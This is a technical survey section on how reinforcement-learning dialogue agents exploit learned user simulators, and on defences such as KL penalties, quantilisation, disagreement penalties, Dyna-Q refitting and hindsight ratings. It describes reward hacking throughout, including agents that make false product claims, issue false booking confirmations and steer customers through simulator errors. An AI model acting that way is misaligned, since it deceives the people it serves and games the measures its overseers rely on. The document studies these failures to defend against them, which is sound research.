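| Method | What it limits | Evidence from dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average change from a reference policy | In common use; a one-message captioning game gives a direct comparison |
| Early stopping | Length of training | Results from two experiments suggest it would have helped |
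| Disagreement penalty | Reliance on replies that partner models disagree about | Borrowed from robotics and control; proposed for user simulators |
| Short continuations | Number of simulated turns in a row | One test, branching off a rule-based simulator's conversations |
| Quantilisation | How much more often the agent does something than a trusted policy would | Borrowed; tested in control tasks and a video game |
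| Human-like planning | Distance between planned and human behaviour | CICERO negotiated with people; AssistanceZero had no dialogue |

### The KL penalty

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for training against a learned reward that the agent might exploit. In the notation used so far, the agent maximises

E[ r(h, a) ] − β · KL( π(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h) ),

where π_ref is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning and β is the price of moving away from it. In practice, each token costs the agent β times the difference between its log-probability under π and under π_ref.

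The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · exp( r(h, a) / β ) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, which makes log(π*/π_ref) equal to r/β minus a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In a conversation of several turns, the same form holds at each turn if r also counts the rewards and penalties still to come.

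The formula penalises an exploit but never rules it out. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain exploit once in 10,000 messages, and the exploit raises simulated success from 50% to 100%. With β at 0.1, the best policy uses it 1.5% of the time. With β at 0.05 it does so 69% of the time, and with β at 0.03, 99.9%. A developer who doesn't know about the exploit can't tell whether a given β is high enough to keep it rare. A high β is safer, but it suppresses an equally rare and equally rewarding honest message by the same amount.

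The penalty also measures changes in wording rather than their effect on the customer. If the reference policy uses an exploit with probability 1 in 10,000 and the agent learns to use it every time, the KL divergence is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 per token reaches 10 after 1,000 tokens. The agent may therefore receive a smaller penalty for one sentence that breaks the simulator than for learning to write more briefly. A habit that the reference policy already has, such as flattery, adds almost nothing to the penalty.

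Developers often set the KL penalty very low. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used a coefficient of 0.001 with scores from 0 to 10. GRPO rescales rewards, so the formula doesn't carry over exactly, but a penalty that small would deter almost no exploit. The low learning rate and the short run of about 300 training steps probably restrained those agents more than the penalty did. *LOGIGEN*'s main runs used no KL penalty. In Lazaridou and colleagues' captioning game, the penalty made the speaker easier for people to understand, but the listener was also learning, so the result is weak evidence about exploitation of a fixed simulator.

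A more selective penalty applies only to known tricks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an agent wrote up to four replies to a patient played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. A judge checked every reply against a list of penalties that changed during training, and the conversation lost reward once for each penalty it triggered. The researchers conclude that the method works in conversations as well as in single replies. Some of the tricks, such as asking several questions at once, had also appeared when the agent wrote single replies to recorded conversations, so they probably exploited the reward model rather than the simulated patient. A judge would have more trouble spotting an ordinary, friendly sentence that the simulated patient trusts too much.

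### Stopping before performance falls

Early stopping needs no change to the reward. The developer saves copies of the agent during training, tests each with a simulator B that was not used in training, and keeps the copy with the highest J_B(π). This would have helped the low-temperature agent in *LOGIGEN*, whose retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked long before training ended. It would also have helped Kreyssig and colleagues' agents, which did better with the unfamiliar simulator after 1,000 conversations than after 4,000. Neither experiment used early stopping to choose its agents.

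Testing on held-out conversations is not enough to catch an agent that exploits its simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* checked its agents every 20 steps on 10,000 held-out conversations and chose the checkpoint with the highest reward as the curve levelled off. This guards against memorising particular requests. But the paper used a held-out simulator only in the final test, so an agent that had found a trick that worked on the training simulator could have scored well in validation by using it there too.

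Choosing the best copy also brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose 15 copies each truly succeed 60% of the time with simulator B, and the developer tests each copy once on each of 165 tasks. The standard error of each score is 3.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will exceed 60% by about 6.6 points on average. More test conversations reduce this overestimate, but the developer still needs a third simulator, or people, to get an unbiased final figure.

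Like any cross-simulator test, the rule fails if B shares the training simulator's error. It also can't separate good habits from bad ones that develop in the same run. An agent may find an exploit in the first hundred steps and learn to handle vague requests only in the last hundred. Every copy is then flawed, and stopping early can only pick the best of them.

### Penalising disagreement between partner models

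With several partner models, the developer can use their disagreement as a warning. Let V_i(a) be the success rate that partner model i predicts after message *a*. Instead of the average prediction, the agent maximises

mean of V_i(a) − λ · standard deviation of V_i(a).

Models trained from different random starting points tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where each has to guess. Here is an invented choice between two messages, with λ at 1:

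| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which date the customer wants | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Odd phrase that models 1 and 2 overrate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| The same phrase if model 3 overrates it too | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The agent would choose the odd phrase if it used only the average. Any λ above about 0.5 reverses that choice. But if the third model makes the same error, the penalty disappears and the odd phrase outscores the alternative by more than before.

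The models are likely to share errors if they were trained on the same recordings or built from similar language models. The penalty also does not help against manipulation. If every model correctly predicts that a customer will believe a false booking confirmation, the models agree and no penalty applies.

The penalty should also compare the models' averages rather than individual simulated conversations, so that the agent is not penalised because people differ. If 70% of customers accept an offer and 30% refuse it, individual conversations will vary even when all the models agree on the 70%. Penalising that variation would discourage the agent from asking open questions simply because customers answer them in different ways. Even when it compares averages, the penalty discourages the agent from trying something new in unusual conversations, where customers may most need it to. Each extra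 model also adds to the computation needed for training.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* proposes simulators that register their own uncertainty but doesn't build one. In a related experiment, *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a dialogue agent against several simulators without penalising disagreement. They used simulated restaurant customers built by Shi and colleagues, and kept some for testing. After a warm-up that chose among the training simulators at random, their method regularly measured the agent's success with each one and held more conversations with those where it did worst. This agent did better than agents trained with a single simulator, both in human evaluation and with simulators it hadn't trained with.

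That is good evidence that variety reduces overfitting, but its effect on exploits depends on how often the agent meets each simulator. In the example above, an agent that met the three models equally often would still learn the odd phrase. It would learn the honest question instead only if model 3 supplied more than about 57% of the conversations. Extra practice with the least satisfied customer moves the mix toward that share. Liu and colleagues' formula also contains a term meant to keep the agent from forgetting simulators it has rarely met, but as printed the term makes those simulators less likely to be selected.

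### Short continuations of real conversations

Another way to limit the damage is to simulate less of each conversation. The developer cuts a recording at some turn and lets the agent and the partner model continue for one or two turns. The simulation bound adds an error for each simulated turn. At a distance of 0.05 per turn, it allows a gap of 0.10R over two turns, compared with 0.25R over five. Each simulation also starts from a real conversation history, where a model fitted to recordings should be most accurate.

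*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* recommends branching from real conversations at every turn, following work on learned models of physical systems, but doesn't test this method.

Ending simulated conversations early discourages long-range planning. A question about the customer's travel dates may prevent a wrong booking four turns later, but in a simulation that ends after two turns it looks like a delay. The developer could have a judge or a critic estimate how the unfinished conversation would have turned out, but the agent can then exploit errors in that estimate.

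Short simulations do not stop an exploit that works in one turn. If a simulated traveller recites its hidden instruction when asked to list everything relevant, the agent needs only one reply to benefit. The recorded conversations that the simulations start from were also held with earlier agents. Once the new agent's habits change how conversations with customers develop, it will face conversation histories that it never practised from.

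Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) tested a version of the idea in dialogue in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. They trained several neural networks, each from a different random start, to imitate a rule-based customer for tasks such as booking hotels and trains. The agent began a conversation with the rule-based customer, and at some point one of the networks took over as the customer until the end. The researchers kept the stretches with a network short and used them only moderately often.

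In one example from Tang and colleagues, an agent trained only with the rule-based customer couldn't say which area a hotel was in. An agent trained with the networks but without such limits booked the hotel, but offered trains arriving at 8:38 and 6:09 to a customer who wanted 15:15. The agent trained with short stretches completed both bookings. Tang and colleagues report that the method improved several existing dialogue agents. Each simulated stretch ran to the end of the conversation, so they didn't have to guess how an unfinished one would turn out. But the conversations they branched from were also simulated, and the networks had learned from the rule-based customer, so any mistakes in how that customer represented people remained.

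### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called quantilisation for choosing actions when an agent's own scores are unreliable. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the messages a human agent might send. It ranks them by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base distribution produces each.

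If D(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) the quantiliser's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and adding up over all actions, gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q.

With q at 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 base messages appears at most once in 1,000 of the agent's messages, even if the simulator gives it a perfect score. Halving q at most doubles that rate, whereas halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 in the earlier example raised the use of the exploit from 1.5% to 69%.

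Drafting n messages and sending the best one has a similar limit. Only a drafted message can be sent, so any given message is at most n times as likely to be sent as it would be with a single draft. Lazaridou and colleagues' best speaker chose among 20 drafts from a frozen caption writer, and Lewis and colleagues' imitation agent chose among ten when it planned ahead. Both did better with people than the same models did without choosing among drafts. These experiments are probably the closest to a test of quantilisation in language, although neither was designed to find exploits.

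Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what the limit implies for performance. Suppose a simulator never underrates a conversation and overrates the base policy's conversations by 0.01 on average. A 0.1-quantiliser with a simulated success rate of 90% then has a real rate of at least 0.90 − 0.01/0.1, or 80%. For a 0.01-quantiliser, the amount subtracted is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the simulator sometimes underrates conversations, because those errors can offset large overestimates in the average. If it can underrate them by up to 0.05, the guaranteed rate for the 0.1-quantiliser drops to 35%.

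Carey's experiments used two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a reward that an agent could game. The pinball agent, for instance, could collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring human play, did better on the true goal than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of all the human play in only one task, a hopping robot, with q at 0.01. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

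A quantiliser's limit also weakens over a conversation, because the agent chooses again at every turn. A 0.1-quantiliser makes an exploit that needs one unusual message about ten times as likely, but one that needs an unusual message at each of five turns can become up to 10⁵ times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but has to assume a form of independence between costs.

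*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the objection mentioned earlier, that someone has to find a trustworthy base distribution and decide how selective to be. It also warns that making the agent more selective will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. For dialogue agents, the base distribution could come from companies' records of what their human staff wrote. But a base policy that imitates those staff also imitates any pressure selling they did, and quantilisation does not remove it.

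### CICERO and human-like planning

An agent that plans with a partner model can exploit it at every move, so the restraint has to be part of the planning. CICERO, which researchers at Meta described in *Science* in 2022, included this restraint in its planning for the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding.

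Imitating human players would have given CICERO a model in which its opponents were gullible. In recorded games, a player who is thanked for agreeing to leave Paris has usually already agreed. A model that has learned this pattern may predict that thanking a player is enough to make them leave. A planner that relied on this prediction would try to dictate its opponents' moves. If CICERO had trained only against copies of itself, it might have learned conventions that people don't follow.

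CICERO therefore started with an imitation model that predicted each player's moves from the board and the messages, and corrected the predictions with a method called piKL. In outline, piKL gives player i's move *a* the probability

π_i(a) ∝ τ_i(a) · exp( Q_i(a) / λ ),

where τ_i is the imitation model's prediction and Q_i(a) is how well the move should turn out for that player. This is the KL-penalised policy again, now as a model of a person. A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, and a small one assumes that they play for advantage. CICERO repeated the calculation many times, since each player's best move depends on everyone else's. It then chose its own move using a smaller λ, which let it avoid common human mistakes without straying far from human play.

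A language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves. Other models then filtered out messages that were nonsensical, didn't match the plan or seemed likely to provoke moves that would hurt CICERO. The partner model's errors had less influence because CICERO used that model's predictions to discard bad messages rather than to search for the most persuasive one. Matching messages to the plan made CICERO less likely to lie about its intentions, though it could still change its plan after sending a message.

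In 40 online games against 82 people, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. This is rare evidence of a planning agent succeeding in conversation with real people. The games don't show how much of the success came from human-like planning, since CICERO used it in every game.

### AssistanceZero and the choice of human model

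*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) varied the partner model directly. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, the block-building game. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The two never exchange words, so the assistant must infer the plan from the blocks the person places or breaks. Each correct placement or removal by either earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. Fooling the person earns nothing, because the score depends on the true plan.

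The researchers built eight simulated builders. Two had learned by reinforcement learning to finish the house as efficiently as possible, which amounts to assuming that people are nearly rational. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had played 18 sessions between them. The other three used piKL to combine an imitation model with planning. The table compares four of the eight with people:

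| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational, PPO algorithm | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Near-rational, AlphaZero algorithm | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The imitation model predicted a person's next action best, but it built far too slowly, probably because small errors added up over a session. The piKL model predicted single actions slightly less well but matched people's overall progress. A simulator can therefore be the best at predicting the next step, which is what fine-tuned user simulators are trained to do, and still get the course of a whole interaction wrong.

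Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all the others. The piKL builders produced the best assistants and the near-rational ones the worst. A near-rational builder makes almost no mistakes, so its assistant gets little practice with people who do. The comparison somewhat favours piKL, because an assistant trained with one piKL builder was tested with the other two and with the three imitation models on which the piKL builders were based.

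The researchers then tested the assistant from the table that was trained with the piKL builder. Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained one's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They liked that it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

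The study shows that training against a piKL model can produce an assistant that helps real people, but not that piKL was the reason, because no participant worked with an assistant trained against a near-rational or purely imitative builder. The study compared piKL with those alternatives only in simulation.

In AssistanceZero, piKL constrains the simulated person but does not limit the assistant's planning. The planning mattered mainly during training. In a test with an imitation model, the assistant built about 27% of the house whether or not it searched ahead before each action.

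Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for conversation. A language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, would play a person with a hidden task, and a second model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would gain nothing by persuading the simulated person that broken code worked. The assistant could still learn to rely on the simulated person explaining the task more clearly than real people do.

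## Defence by using real conversations and checkable outcomes

Limiting the agent does not correct the partner model's mistakes. That requires evidence from outside the model, such as how people reply to this agent and whether they get what they wanted.

### Deep Dyna-Q

In *Deep Dyna-Q*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to book cinema tickets by talking to people, and used a partner model to get more practice out of each real conversation. The agent chose dialogue acts, such as asking for the theatre or stating a time, and a separate program turned each act into a sentence. The partner model, which they called a world model, was a small neural network. It used the state of the conversation and the agent's last act to predict the customer's next act, the reward and whether the conversation would end.

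The researchers first trained the agent and the world model on 280 human conversations. They then repeated four steps:

1. The agent talks to one real user. It usually picks the act with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. Success earns 80 points, failure costs 40 and each turn costs 1.
2. The agent updates its value estimates from stored real conversations.
3. The world model trains on the same conversations.
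4. The agent holds K conversations with the world model, stores them separately and updates its estimates from them too.

Each update moves Q(s, a), the estimated value of act *a* in state *s*, towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best act in the next state. The same rule applies to real and simulated conversations, so a reward that the world model wrongly predicts raises the estimate just as a real one would.

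Step 3 is what a frozen simulator lacks. To measure its effect, Peng and colleagues ran the experiment with a hand-written simulator in the place of real users:

| Agent | Success after 100 "real" conversations | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 42.6% | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| Frozen world model, K = 10 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| Updated world model, K = 10 | 66.2% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
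| No world model, ten times the "real" conversations | 79.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% |

The frozen model helped the agent early on, but that advantage was gone by the end. The updated model preserved most of the benefit of having ten times as many real conversations.

Five agents then trained with people, who worked from assigned goals and could give up at any time. After 100 conversations, the agent without a world model succeeded 0% of the time, while the one with K = 10 succeeded 55.6% of the time. After 150, the rates were 40.8% and 64.2%.

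Simulated conversations helped training early on, even when they were inaccurate, but tended to hurt it later, so the researchers reduced K partway through. This fits the earlier point that a simulator's errors matter more once the remaining versions of an agent serve people about equally well. It doesn't prove exploitation, because inaccurate practice could also hurt an agent that hadn't learned to exploit the simulator.

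### Filtering simulated conversations and rationing real ones

Reducing K by hand takes trial and error. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, instead trained a discriminator to estimate the probability that a conversation was real, and let the agent learn from a simulated one only if the estimate was between 0.45 and 0.55. For a perfect discriminator that sees equal numbers of each kind, the estimate is

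D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_sim(x)).

The accepted range then includes only conversations that the simulator produces between 0.82 and 1.22 times as often as people do. If 60% of real customers accept an offer and 95% of simulated ones do, D is 0.39 for an acceptance and 0.89 for a refusal. The filter would discard both outcomes, and the agent would have to learn about that offer from real customers. A discriminator trained on a few hundred conversations will be much less exact.

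The results, again with a hand-written simulator in the place of people, are less tidy than the idea:

| Agent (K = 10 where it has a world model) | Success at round 100 | Round 200 | Round 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| Frozen world model, no filter | 34.7% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Updated world model, no filter | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| Filter with a trained discriminator | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
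| Filter with an untrained discriminator | 71.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% |

With the frozen model and no reduction in K, the agent ended up failing all 150 test conversations, even though it also kept practising with the stand-in for real users. The filter prevented that collapse. But the agent with an untrained discriminator, which has no information about how people talk, did better than the agent with the trained one. Something other than realism, perhaps chance, must explain part of the benefit. By round 300, the agent with no world model was performing best.

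In Su and colleagues' test with people, the filtered agent significantly outperformed the others. The agents came from round 100, so the test confirms only the early advantage.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a variant in *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q*. The agent practises with the world model until a similar classifier rates a simulated conversation too unrealistic, then returns to a real user. To choose what to practise, the method sorts customers' goals into 128 categories and draws a number for each from a normal distribution centred on the agent's failure rate there, with a wider spread for categories it has tested less. The next simulated conversation uses a goal from the category with the highest number, while real users' goals remain random.

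At round 200, this agent succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best ordinary Deep Dyna-Q agent and 67.3% for the agent with no world model. By round 300, the three were within four percentage points of each other, a difference that could be chance with 150 test conversations each. This agent also did better than the other two in conversations with people, which were tested at round 150.

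*Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies goal selection to real conversations and limits them with a budget. A conversation with a person uses one unit, one in which a human expert takes the agent's role uses two, and a simulated one uses none. For each goal, the agent first practises with the world model. If it succeeds at least two-thirds of the time, it learns from those simulated conversations. If it succeeds a third of the time or less, an expert demonstrates. If its success rate is between the two, it talks to a person.

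With human users and a budget of 200, this agent reached 75.4% success by round 100, against 42.0% for Deep Dyna-Q and 30.3% for an agent without a world model. By round 200, the success rates were 76.3%, 66.9% and 54.0%. Some of that lead must come from the experts' demonstrations, which the other agents didn't get.

The rule has a serious flaw as a defence against exploits, because it assigns real conversations to goals on which the agent does badly in simulation, while an exploit makes the agent do well there. If a trick makes the agent succeed every time with the world model, the rule assigns no real conversations to that goal, and nobody finds out that the trick fails on people. The schedule also uses most of the real conversations early, although the previous experiments found that simulated conversations do the most harm late. A developer worried about exploits would hold back some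 real conversations for the end and use some of them on goals where the agent appears to do very well in simulation.

### What language-model training kept

Work on the original method continued until at least 2024. *Scheduled Curiosity-Deep Dyna-Q*, published that year, builds on the same cycle of real practice, simulated practice and updates to the simulator. Training for language-model agents has mostly kept the simulated practice and dropped the updates. Phan and colleagues, for example, fit their simulator to human data and then freeze it.

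The reason is probably the number of real conversations required. The early agents chose from a short list of acts and used networks with layers of 80 units, so 150 conversations made a visible difference. A run of 33,000 conversations, with one real conversation for every ten simulated ones, would need 3,000 real ones.

Some recent methods offer a partial defence. *TRACER* (2026) fine-tunes a simulator on real dialogues and then trains it further in conversation with an assistant, so the simulator learns to cope with the consequences of its own replies. But that assistant is fixed, and an agent in training will create conversation histories that the fixed assistant never did. Cai and colleagues revise the simulated user during training, but they work from simulated transcripts, which can't show their coding agent what a real person would have said.

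### Refitting the simulator to the agent's own conversations

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* proposes updating the simulator through data aggregation, a method from imitation learning. The developer deploys the current agent, records how people reply to it, adds these conversations to the older recordings and refits the simulator. The agent then trains against the new version, and the cycle repeats.

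Refitting the simulator to the agent's new conversations with real people addresses distribution shift directly, because the agent's behaviour determines which conversations the developer collects. In the earlier exploit, the request "please list everything relevant to your booking" makes the simulated customer recite its instructions. If that request appeared in 1% of recorded turns, a thousand old turns would contain about ten human replies to it. Once the agent makes the request in every conversation, a thousand new conversations contain a thousand replies, nearly all of them vague. A simulator refitted to these replies should stop reciting its instructions, and the request should stop earning reward.

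The coverage constant κ from the earlier error bound generalizes this. If new conversations with the current agent make up half the data, no situation can be more than twice as common with that agent as it is in the data, so κ is at most 2. Before, it might have been 100 or infinite. This limit is no longer guaranteed once training changes the agent, so one round of new conversations isn't enough. The repeated attacks on KataGo suggest that each round may also bring a new exploit.

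Each round needs a fair number of people, because estimating a particular offer's acceptance rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 replies. Developers can save some effort by testing the old simulator on the new conversations before refitting it. If it predicts people's replies about as well as it did on the old recordings, the agent's behaviour has probably not changed much.

Using real conversations also exposes people to an agent that may have learned something bad. Participants in the Deep Dyna-Q experiment had assigned goals and no tickets at stake, so a failed conversation only wasted their time, but a real traveller could lose a seat. The obvious precautions are to train in simulation until the agent is competent, send it a small share of customers, and require a person to approve any change that is hard to undo. These precautions also affect the evidence, because if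 staff stop a bad booking, the recordings won't show how the customer would have reacted to it.

Refitting the simulator on real conversations, like other ways of making it more realistic, does nothing to prevent manipulation. If real customers thank the agent for a false confirmation, the refitted simulator learns to thank the agent too.

### Learning from live services

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe parts of this cycle in use or proposed for use:

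- *Grounded in Reality* (2025) trained an agent on recorded conversations to ask about symptoms before recommending over-the-counter medicine, then deployed it to thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, it collected complete information at a rate of 93%, and 88% of its questions counted as good ones. Neither figure shows whether the recommendations were right.
- *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch. It reports sustained gains in user engagement, which a chatbot could also raise by making people dependent on it.
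- *CARE* (2026) describes five rounds of improvement to a food-delivery platform's customer-service agent in seven regions.
- In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the updated model goes back to the user's side after each round to gather new experience, while training stays on the developer's servers.

The comparison in *CARE* is a good example for other studies to follow. Its agent and the incumbent, GPT-5.4, serve different customers over the same period, so a quiet month can't be mistaken for an improvement. Comparing one round with the next is harder, because engineers also changed the software around the model. The main live measure is the share of ratings with four or five stars, which still measures approval, so an agent that falsely promised refunds might score well.

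All of these loops use real conversations to improve the agent. Published examples that also refit a simulated user between deployments are harder to find, so whether the full cycle is worth the extra work is largely untested. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed set of real conversations. It predicts major gains from learning continually after deployment but leaves testing this to future work.

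### Rewards that check the outcome

An agent trained with a database check gets no reward for a false confirmation, but it can still come to depend on its simulator, as in the *LOGIGEN* experiment. For example, if a simulated traveller reveals its fallback option too readily, the agent still earns the full reward for booking the right flight.

Cai and colleagues argue that changing the reward can't fix this problem, because the fault lies in the interaction that produced it. They sometimes replace the language model that plays the customer with a rule-based customer, which reveals each fact only under set conditions. Suppose each conversation uses only one of the two, and a trick always works on the language model but never on the rule-based customer. An honest approach that succeeds 70% of the time will then do better than the trick only if the rule-based customer is used in more than 30%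 of conversations. The rule-based customer has errors too, but they are probably different from the language model's.

The check can also be wrong. Cai and colleagues list tools that fail silently, tasks that no agent could complete and verifiers that reject successful conversations. The last fault is especially harmful with GRPO. If the customer accepts an equally good flight that the task's author didn't think of, the conversation scores 0, and the update makes the agent less likely to serve customers this way.

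The database does not record many important outcomes during the conversation. Cancellations, returns and repeat calls are more informative, but they come days later, and only after conversations with real people.

### Ratings after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated consequence of the conversation before they give feedback. The method is meant to provide the benefit of delayed feedback without the delay.

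The method was tested on a shopping chatbot, a Llama model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played a customer who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask about the products' features because it couldn't see them. The simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and then said which shop had served it better. In one version it answered immediately, while in the "partial hindsight" version it first found out whether its purchase met the requirement. Each chatbot learned from 10,000 of these comparisons.

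The researchers also scored the customer's actual outcome. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing 0, and buying a suitable product 1, or less if price mattered and a cheaper one was also suitable. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, no television on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, and the customer bought one. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did, and the customer bought nothing.

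Two hundred people then took the customer's place across ten shopping scenarios, half of them with each kind of chatbot. They chose questions from a short menu, received replies the chatbot had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
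|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

This experiment is the test for manipulation suggested earlier. The first chatbot had learned to make false claims by training against a simulated customer, and those claims worked on real customers until they learned the truth. The experiment therefore provides the human evidence that Williams and colleagues' study lacked, although the shoppers weren't spending their own money on something they needed.

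Hindsight changes which prediction determines the reward. Without it, evaluators have to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence their guess. Hindsight replaces that guess with an outcome supplied by a separate model. If that model doesn't read the conversation, the chatbot's words can't make its prediction more favourable. Liang and colleagues conclude that even an inaccurate model of consequences gives the chatbot no incentive to manipulate the model's errors.

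That conclusion is too strong, because the agent can influence which purchase the customer makes even though it can't change what the model predicts for a given purchase. Suppose the model predicts a satisfaction of 9 for television A and 7 for television B, but buyers' actual satisfaction would be 4 and 7. The agent gets more reward by steering everyone to A, and it can do so using only true statements. This is the optimizer's curse again, now caused by errors in the simulated consequences. The shopping experiment hardly tests this problem, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact that the product details usually settle.

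Hindsight also reveals only the consequences that someone thought to simulate. In the user study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training follows the same rule, a chatbot could wrongly tell a customer that nothing suitable is in stock, and the customer would never learn about the product they missed. The booking agent that talked people out of their plans exploited a similar gap. To close this gap, the simulation would have to show customers what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Developers could check those predictions only against real customers who made the other choice.
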